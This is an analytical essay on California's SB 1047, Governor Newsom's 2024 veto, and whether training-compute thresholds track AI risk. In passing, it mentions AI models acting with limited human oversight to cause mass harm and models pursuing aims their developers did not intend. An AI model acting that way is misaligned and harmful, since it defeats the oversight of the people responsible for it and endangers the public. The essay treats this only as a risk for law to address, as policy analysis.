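# Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the case against regulating AI by model size

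## What SB 1047 would have done and which models it covered

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because he thought a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. Whether he was right depends partly on the bill's details, including how it measured size.

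The bill concerned foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Developers train these models on a broad range of text and other data, and they or their customers then adapt the models to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. In 2024 Congress had passed no law on their safety. Major developers had voluntarily agreed with the White House and several foreign governments to test their models for dangerous capabilities, CalMatters (2024) reported. Wiener's bill would have turned such promises into legal duties for any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

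### Training compute

A foundation model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English, and predicts each next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on numbers with a fractional part.

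Engineers can estimate the total from two quantities that they know before they start:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted. SB 1047 did not include this rule; it set a total number of operations but gave no method for counting toward it.

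For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the bill's threshold of 10^26. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, at 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer can cross the threshold by adding either parameters or tokens. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach it with about 42 trillion tokens.

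The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, but it is easily mistaken for a speed when people write the unit as "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second. The bill used a speed in one place, its definition of a computing cluster, which required a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. If a cluster that only just met that definition could run constantly at its maximum, it would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of its maximum, it would take about a month.

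### The coverage test

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the two houses sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

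A model could meet one condition without meeting the other. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million. The trillion-parameter model above, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would have been covered only if computing cost more than about 83 cents per 10^18 operations. If the price fell to 50 cents, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model would have to exceed that amount to be covered. As computing got cheaper, the bill would have covered fewer models than a 10^26 threshold alone would have.

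The bill also covered some fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and whoever made it took on a developer's duties. This applied only if the original model was covered, so someone could fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model above with another 3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 6.6 × 10^25, and the result would still be outside the bill.

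Lesser modifications produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. The term also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly drafted. It covers copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less is not a derivative. This may have been a mistake, since elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning regardless of cost.

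SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so that they covered the models posing a significant risk of the harms the bill addressed. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause such harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

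The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar thresholds, which would only have risen with inflation. Even if it had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 or 10^24, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt, however dangerous it proved. The bill was therefore more adaptable than the 10^26 figure alone suggests, but only the Legislature could have extended it to cheaper models.

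### Critical harm

The duties in the bill aimed at a short list of extreme outcomes, which it called critical harms. A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which a model conducts or gives precise instructions for, lead to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
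- a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In the weapons category, harm counted only if it involved mass casualties, regardless of the dollar damage, and the bill never defined "mass casualties". The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from larger software that included the model, if the model had not materially contributed to what that software could do.

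This list would not have covered a hiring program that rejected qualified applicants because of their race, whatever the size of the model behind it. Other bills before the Legislature dealt with problems closer to that kind. SB 1047 was one of roughly 50 AI bills that session, on subjects from jobs to deepfakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

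### What developers would have had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

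The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, review it every year and publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and the like. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later modifications, and under what conditions the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

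Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it, even internally, for anything except training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

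"Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are terms from ordinary negligence law, and they leave much to a court's judgment. The California Legislature listed factors for the court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so no checklist would have guaranteed compliance. The developer would not have had to prove its model harmless, however.

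From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General, and the company would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about dangers. Staff at the developer of a covered model could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even one below the bill's size threshold.

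SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have had to approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. Developers would not have needed a license or other permission from the board to release a model.

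The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, a court order or civil penalties. The main penalty would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Its maximum depended on the cost of the model's training compute, which the bill also used to define the models it covered. The limit was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

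In 2025, California enacted a law on frontier models, SB 53, without SB 1047's bar on release or its audits. In its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

### Passage, supporters and opponents

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August, after criticism from industry, Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges and a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division from the bill. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 votes to 9.

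The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and Encode sponsored SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, although Fortune (2024) quoted him calling it a "tough call". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for changes and got some of them. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) described the company's position afterwards as "cautious support". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain.

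OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set rules on AI, rather than each state setting its own. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his, but did not expect one soon. The enrolled text deferred to federal law wherever the two conflicted, which addressed the concern about federal conflict but not the prospect of fifty different state laws in the meantime.

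Meta objected on behalf of open-source development, the practice of publishing models for anyone to download and change. In a statement quoted by CalMatters, it said the bill would "stifle AI development in California". The amendments only partly addressed this concern. A company that published its model would not have needed to be able to switch off other people's copies, but it would still have had to take reasonable care that derivatives, including those outside its control, did not cause critical harm. This would have been a real burden for a company like Meta, because users of a published model can strip out its safeguards.

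Other opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Several prominent Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of fine-tuning could repair it.

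Both sides said the public agreed with them. In late August, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, asked Californians about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm without mentioning any costs, and found about 70 percent in support. The Chamber of Commerce told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28 percent in support and 46 percent opposed. Under the enrolled text, a company would have become the developer of a covered model only if it spent more than $100 million on computing to train one, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that was already covered.

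## The arguments of the veto message

Newsom (2024) explained his decision in a letter of less than three pages to the State Senate. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, but did not dispute that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The key question, he wrote, was whether to base regulation on the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

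SB 1047 used both size and risk. A model's size determined whether its developer had to assess it, and the result of the assessment determined whether the developer could release it. A state that wanted to evaluate the actual risks of AI systems would still have to decide which of many thousands of models to evaluate, and the bill selected them by size. Newsom thought size was a bad criterion for four reasons: it left out dangerous small models, burdened harmless uses of large ones, lacked a basis in evidence, and could not keep up with the technology.

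### Smaller models and the "false sense of security"

A rule is under-inclusive if it misses some of the dangerous cases. Newsom made this charge in two sentences, but the full argument needs five steps:

1. Among developers, SB 1047 would put duties only on those with the largest and most expensive models.
2. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
3. The bill would therefore leave some dangerous models without rules.
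4. The public would wrongly believe that the law had AI under control.
5. A law that leaves this gap and encourages this belief is worse than no law.

The first step is accurate, since the bill would have put safety duties on developers of large models and operators of large computing clusters but none on developers who made only smaller models. The second is a prediction that depends on how closely danger tracks training compute. Newsom never stated the fifth, which is the hardest to defend. The veto blocked the duties for large models without adding any for small ones, so the gap in the bill's coverage cannot by itself be a reason to prefer the veto.

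The veto therefore needs another justification. One possibility is the harm to innovation, which Newsom mentioned at the end of the same sentence. But that is a separate objection, and it would apply even more strongly to a bill with no gap, which would burden more companies. The other possibility is the false sense of security itself. A signed law might have persuaded legislators that they had dealt with the problem. It might also have spread to other states. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that SB 1047 would have set "a de facto national standard", so other states could have copied a flawed threshold before anyone fixed it. Newsom offered no evidence for either effect. The Legislature that passed SB 1047 also sent him more than a dozen other AI bills that session, so passing one AI bill does not seem to have made it less willing to pass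 others.

The obvious reply is that California could have signed this bill and then written a second one for small models. In a line-by-line response to the letter on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Michael Cohen's argument for starting with the bigger models and amending the law later. Nothing in SB 1047 would have prevented this, and the California Legislature had specified that the bill's duties were cumulative with those under any other law.

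Lawmakers also had a reason to leave small models out. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, pointed out that treating the most expensive models differently keeps barriers to entry low for startups. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that the exemption for small models was a proxy for exempting small companies. He found it comical that Newsom criticized this exemption while Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for protecting "small entrepreneurs and academia". Anyone who objects that the bill left out dangerous small models has to either accept new burdens on these entrepreneurs and academics or find a test that separates the few dangerous small models from the many harmless ones.

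Ashwinee Panda defended Newsom's prediction, calling the passage "remarkably prescient" because developers were learning to transfer the abilities of large models through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. If dangerous abilities move to small models quickly enough, rules for large models will prevent less harm, and the fifth step becomes easier to believe. But distillation begins with a large model, so the safeguards on that model would still matter.

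### High-risk uses and "basic functions"

In the next paragraph of the letter, Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The sentence that follows begins with "Instead" and objects that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system is involved. This is a complaint about over-inclusion, or burdening harmless cases. Its premises are roughly these:

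1. The danger of an AI system depends on where people deploy it, which decisions it makes and what data it handles.
2. The bill's duties did not vary with any of these things.
3. A large model doing something trivial would therefore face the same standards as one doing something dangerous.
4. The law should not impose strict standards on harmless uses.

Reporters often treated this argument and the point about small models as one. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, Ben Fritz and a colleague wrote that Newsom rejected the bill because it applied only to the biggest models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk situations. They added that small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while large ones may do customer service. On that reading, Newsom wanted rules for small models in hospitals and utilities.

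Newsom did not write that. His sentence on small models is in a separate paragraph and compares their danger with that of "the models targeted by SB 1047", which the Legislature chose because they might help cause mass casualties or enormous damage. It most naturally means that a small model might do the same, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. His sentence on high-risk environments leads only to the complaint about excessive burdens. The merged reading has some merit, since a law that took deployment into account could add duties in hospitals as well as remove them elsewhere, but Newsom mentioned only the duties he thought excessive.

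Many readers saw only half of the veto message's argument. The Office of the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), quoted the passage on basic functions but left out the one on small models. So did the Associated Press story *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* (2024), published by ABC News. Brice reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, but that proposal is not in the letter. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) contradicts its own headline by calling the bill "insufficiently broad" in the first sentence.

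Mowshowitz answered the over-inclusion complaint by writing that the bill "does not restrict functions at all", only the release of unsafe models. He was right about who would have had duties under the bill. A shop that ran a customer-service chatbot on another company's model would have had none, unless it had retrained the model on a huge scale. But he went too far when he added that a developer would be "in the clear" after release. Annual audits, yearly reviews and incident reports would have continued, even for a developer whose tests had found no danger, and the cost might have reached customers through higher prices. Mowshowitz also noted that opponents had forced the removal of an earlier "limited duty exception", which would have relieved developers of much of this work for models that they could show lacked hazardous abilities. Keeping the exception would have addressed much of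 Newsom's complaint.

A more basic difficulty is that several of the bill's duties began before training, when a model has not yet been deployed. The developer may have plans for it, but a general-purpose model that answers customers' questions can also help someone write malicious code, and once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with them. A rule based on use could not specify, before training, how well a developer must guard the model against theft, because a thief could use it for any purpose.

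Opponents of the bill argued instead that because developers cannot foresee every use, the law should not hold them responsible for what their customers do. From the New World's *Need to Know* compares developers to car makers, who are liable when a car malfunctions but not for everything that drivers do with it. According to the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson's *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM, supporters replied that developers are in the best position to prevent critical harms and that the public would have too little protection if only malicious users were held responsible.

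The car comparison works best where the police can catch the driver and an insurer can pay for the damage. Neither is likely after a biological attack. SB 1047 also would have required less of developers than the comparison implies. They would have had to take reasonable care against a few extreme harms, but not to guarantee their customers' good behavior.

### Whether the two complaints fit together

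State Senator Wiener thought that Newsom was contradicting himself. In his statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summed up the governor's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". But both criticisms could be right, because a crude test can make mistakes in both directions. A minimum driving age, for example, keeps some careful teenagers off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it.

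The two complaints would be consistent if a developer's duties should depend on the actual risk its system poses and size is a poor guide to that risk. Newsom wrote something close to this when he posed his key question. A law based on this principle would add duties for developers of dangerous small models and reduce them for developers of harmless large ones.

Newsom's complaint about small models concerns what a model can do, while his complaint about basic functions concerns what people use it for. Suppose a bank uses a large model only to answer questions about opening hours, but the same model could give a determined user working instructions for making a nerve agent. The model needs strict safeguards if judged by its abilities, but hardly any if judged by its use. The letter does not settle such a case. Ability looks like the better guide for catastrophic harms, because a user can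 put a model to a different use in a moment, but use matters more for a decision about a loan.

The principle also needs a practical test. Nobody can measure the actual risk of a model that does not exist yet, so a law that applies before training has to start with a proxy for risk. Newsom rejected the bill's proxy and did not propose another. A legislator who accepted both of his complaints as stated might have written a bill with a lower size threshold and an exemption for models that passed safety tests. That bill would have covered many more companies. But earlier that month, Newsom had warned that even SB 1047 could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Piper and Mowshowitz both doubted that he would have signed anything broader, though his motives do not affect whether the argument is sound.

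### The demand for evidence

Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but according to the press release from his office, he asked three experts to help develop such an analysis for frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Presumably they would measure how the models' abilities had grown, project the trend forward and ask when it might become dangerous.

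Newsom objected that SB 1047 was not informed by an empirical analysis of the trajectory of AI systems and their capabilities. This objection justifies a veto only if safety rules need such an analysis, the bill lacked an adequate one, and waiting for it would do less harm than acting without it. Newsom asserted the need for evidence but named no finding that the bill ignored or contradicted, and he did not weigh the harm of delay.

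Wiener replied in his statement that some of the leading minds in AI had crafted the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". That is an appeal to authority, and Li and Chayes, who were also authorities, had opposed the bill. He gave KQED a better answer, saying that people were already trying to cause the harms in question and that the issue was whether AI would make it easier for them. He called this "not science fiction at all". Still, the fact that people are trying to cause harm does not show how much a model would help them.

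Supporters of the veto argued for basing regulation on evidence more fully than Newsom did. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, had written to him that AI rules should address demonstrated harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination, rather than hypothetical ones. She also argued that the science of AI safety was at a very early stage and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not finished its work on tests and protocols. Samuelson, who summarized the letter, agreed that legislators should act on evidence of "actual or imminent harms, not conjecture".

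Lofgren's point about testing is serious, because a duty to assess a model carefully is worth less if nobody yet knows how to do it well. Her demand for demonstrated harm is harder to accept. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, no existing model had cost $100 million when Newsom vetoed the bill, so no covered model existed that could have harmed anyone. By her standard, the state could have regulated such models only after one had caused serious damage. Newsom's standard was looser, since a trajectory analysis looks ahead and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The experts he appointed went on to move further from Lofgren's position and titled one section of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) "Evidence-Based Policymaking Beyond Observed Harms".

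The strongest reply to Newsom is that the bill would have produced the evidence he wanted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) includes his veto message among several prominent calls for evidence-based policy, and warns that postponing transparency rules on the grounds that they are "not evidence-based" is counterproductive. Anyone attempting a trajectory analysis would want the published protocols, test records, audits and incident reports that SB 1047 would have required. Without the bill, researchers had to rely largely on what companies chose to share.

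This reply works better for the disclosure rules than for the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also quotes an article by seventeen researchers who argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A rule that could keep a $100 million model off the market is more committal than one that makes a company publish a test plan. Newsom might have had good grounds to object to the first rule and accept the second, but a California governor can strike out individual items only in spending bills, so he had to sign or reject SB 1047 as a whole.

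### Keeping pace with the technology

Newsom called adaptability "critical" for regulating a technology "still in its infancy", and wrote that any effective framework would have to keep pace with the technology. Hardly anyone in the debate disagreed. But this counts against SB 1047 only if the bill could not keep pace, and he did not defend that premise.

Much of the bill was adjustable. It would have required a state agency to issue new audit rules and safety guidance every year, along with revised compute thresholds. Its standard of reasonable care also depended partly on what developers of similarly powerful models did, so the standard could have risen as the industry improved, without any change to the text.

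But the agency could only have changed the compute threshold, not replaced it with another measure, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It also could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, which was meant to exclude models from small companies, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling. The bill would therefore have covered less of the danger as better methods made capable models cheaper to train. For example, a model that cost $30 million in 2028 would have been exempt even if it was as capable as one that cost $150 million in 2025.

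This is arguably the best case against SB 1047 to be drawn from the letter, though Newsom did not combine the points about adaptability and small models in this way. The Legislature could easily have fixed the fault later by amending the dollar figure without changing the rest of the law.

### What Newsom conceded, and how each side responded

Newsom conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and called for proactive guardrails and clear, enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role where national security was at stake. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. This put him at odds with OpenAI, which had opposed the bill largely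 because it wanted federal rules.

Mowshowitz found these concessions hard to reconcile with the veto, since SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols. The two could be consistent, because Newsom did not specify who must adopt the protocols or whether the law should compel them to. "Bad actors" might mean criminals who misuse AI, whereas the bill's main penalties fell on developers. Still, it would be strange to insist that protocols "must" exist but leave them to each company's discretion. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that, two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived parts of the bill.

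In his statement, Wiener welcomed the governor's agreement that the risks were real. But he called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" and warned that nobody could enforce the industry's voluntary commitments. He also complained that Newsom's office could have raised its criticisms while the Legislature still had time to change the bill. This complaint matters most for the objections that an amendment could have met, such as the one to the fixed cost threshold.

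Business groups welcomed the veto for somewhat different reasons from Newsom's. Google thanked him for helping California lead in "building responsible AI tools", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Jennifer Barrera, head of the California Chamber of Commerce, said in a chamber statement that the bill would have stifled innovation. She asked for future rules to conform to national standards and for the state to do more to enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI.

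The policy writer Dean Ball defended the veto in more detail in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill because it tried to enact too many separate policies at once. Of its major provisions, which ranged from audits to identity checks for data-center customers, he thought only liability had received much public debate. Newsom's complaint about basic functions was instead that the bill covered too wide a range of harmless activity. Ball also didn't want the state to regulate each use of AI instead, because he feared this would overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork. He suggested that advocates split SB 1047 into smaller bills and try again with audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements.

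## How well training compute predicts danger

Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the models SB 1047 covered, or even more so. People often confuse two versions of this claim. One is that small models will eventually be able to do whatever today's large ones can. In that case, rules for the largest models would still cover each new danger when it first appears. The other is that small models are as dangerous as the largest models that exist at the same time, in which case such rules may miss a danger altogether.

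### Why lawmakers chose compute

SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, so it needed a measure that developers would know by then. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the best one. Companies already estimate it in advance because a large run can use tens of thousands of chips. Cloud providers can check the total from a customer's usage without seeing the model's design. Cost also rises with compute. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts most startups and academics.

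Compute is also hard to cheat on. If the law went by test scores, a developer might be able to change a model's score on one test without changing much else about the model. But a developer who uses the same methods with less compute to stay under a threshold will end up with a less capable model.

The connection between compute and danger has three links. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, in regular patterns called scaling laws. A model with a lower loss usually does better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. All three links are loose, and danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

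US policy defines the most advanced AI by training compute, cluster size and chip performance, which are easy to measure. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes the policy for not using AI's real-world effects instead. But nobody can observe a model's effects until after its release, when it may be too late to withdraw it.

Outsiders have found compute harder to check than Heim and Koessler hoped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has had to use companies' access to hardware and models' test scores to infer which models passed 10^25 FLOP. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 has no compute estimate for most of the newest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI labels its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "Speculative". Journalists and academics cannot demand the real figures, as a regulator could.

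### More efficient training

Better methods and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering abilities it once covered. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047, would take a ninth of that after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

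When Newsom vetoed the bill, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell roughly threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts that Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this requirement halved about every eight months. Several later estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold. That guess included the effect of post-training, the work developers do to improve a model after the main training run, such as teaching it to reason step by step.

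*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, puts the rate higher still. For each level of capability, the researcher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold each year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

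| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | standard estimate in 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold | high end of Epoch AI's range | 4 × 10^22 |

These figures are rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a similar comparison produced yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and calls the method "quite unreliable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) relies on narrower measurements that cluster around threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

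The tenfold estimate is probably the most useful for setting a legal threshold because it includes gains from better data and post-training as well as better algorithms, and lawmakers have to consider every way of building a capable model cheaply. At that rate, and at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a capability that cost $70 million in compute would cost about $700,000 two years later. Even at the twofold rate, the same capability would need only a quarter of the threshold compute after two years.

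Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also help large runs more, a developer that trains only small models will fall further behind. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far less compute than modern models are trained with, so the researchers had to extrapolate to larger runs.

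### Distillation

A small developer can also give its model the abilities of a larger one by distillation, which means training it on the larger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent as much compute as training BERT, not counting the compute already used to train BERT itself.

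SB 1047 would probably not have covered most distilled models. A new model that has only learned from a covered model's answers is not a copy of that model, so it would not have counted as a derivative.

Distillation may help explain how some Chinese companies stay close to American ones with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), combined. Distillation can bring a small model close to a large one soon after the large one appears, but it cannot by itself put the small model ahead, because a developer can distill only what the larger model already does.

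### Computation at run time

People can also get better results from a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make many attempts from which the user picks the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that this might make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, found that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

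Running a model for longer seems to improve its capabilities a lot. After the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Some of that gain must come from the extra training that teaches models to reason, so the gain overstates the effect of running them for longer.

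*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer who uses 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can get the same performance with about a tenth of the computation at run time. If this tradeoff also works in reverse, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using 3 to 10 times as much computation for each answer. That would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but might not be for someone planning a single attack.

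Running a model for longer has limits, though. Ord noted that performance tends to level off, so a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) added in *Scoping and Definitions Comments* that when two models get the same computation at run time, the one with more training usually does better. The developer of the largest model can also let it reason for a long time. So longer running, like distillation, mainly helps small models match what large ones did earlier.

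Lawmakers could not easily add run-time computation to a threshold. As Ord observed, such a threshold would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. A developer cannot know how people will use a model before releasing it, let alone before training it.

### Narrow models

Newsom wrote specifically about specialized models, and their danger is especially hard to predict from compute. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous organism even if it cannot write text. A regulator cannot use the scaling laws for language models to work out how much compute such a model would need to become dangerous.

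President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, dealt with this by setting two thresholds. Developers had to report general models above 10^26 FLOP and models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower. SB 1047 adopted only the general threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly suggests one audit threshold for general capability and others for specific kinds of risk. California could have met Newsom's objection on this point by adding a second threshold to the bill.

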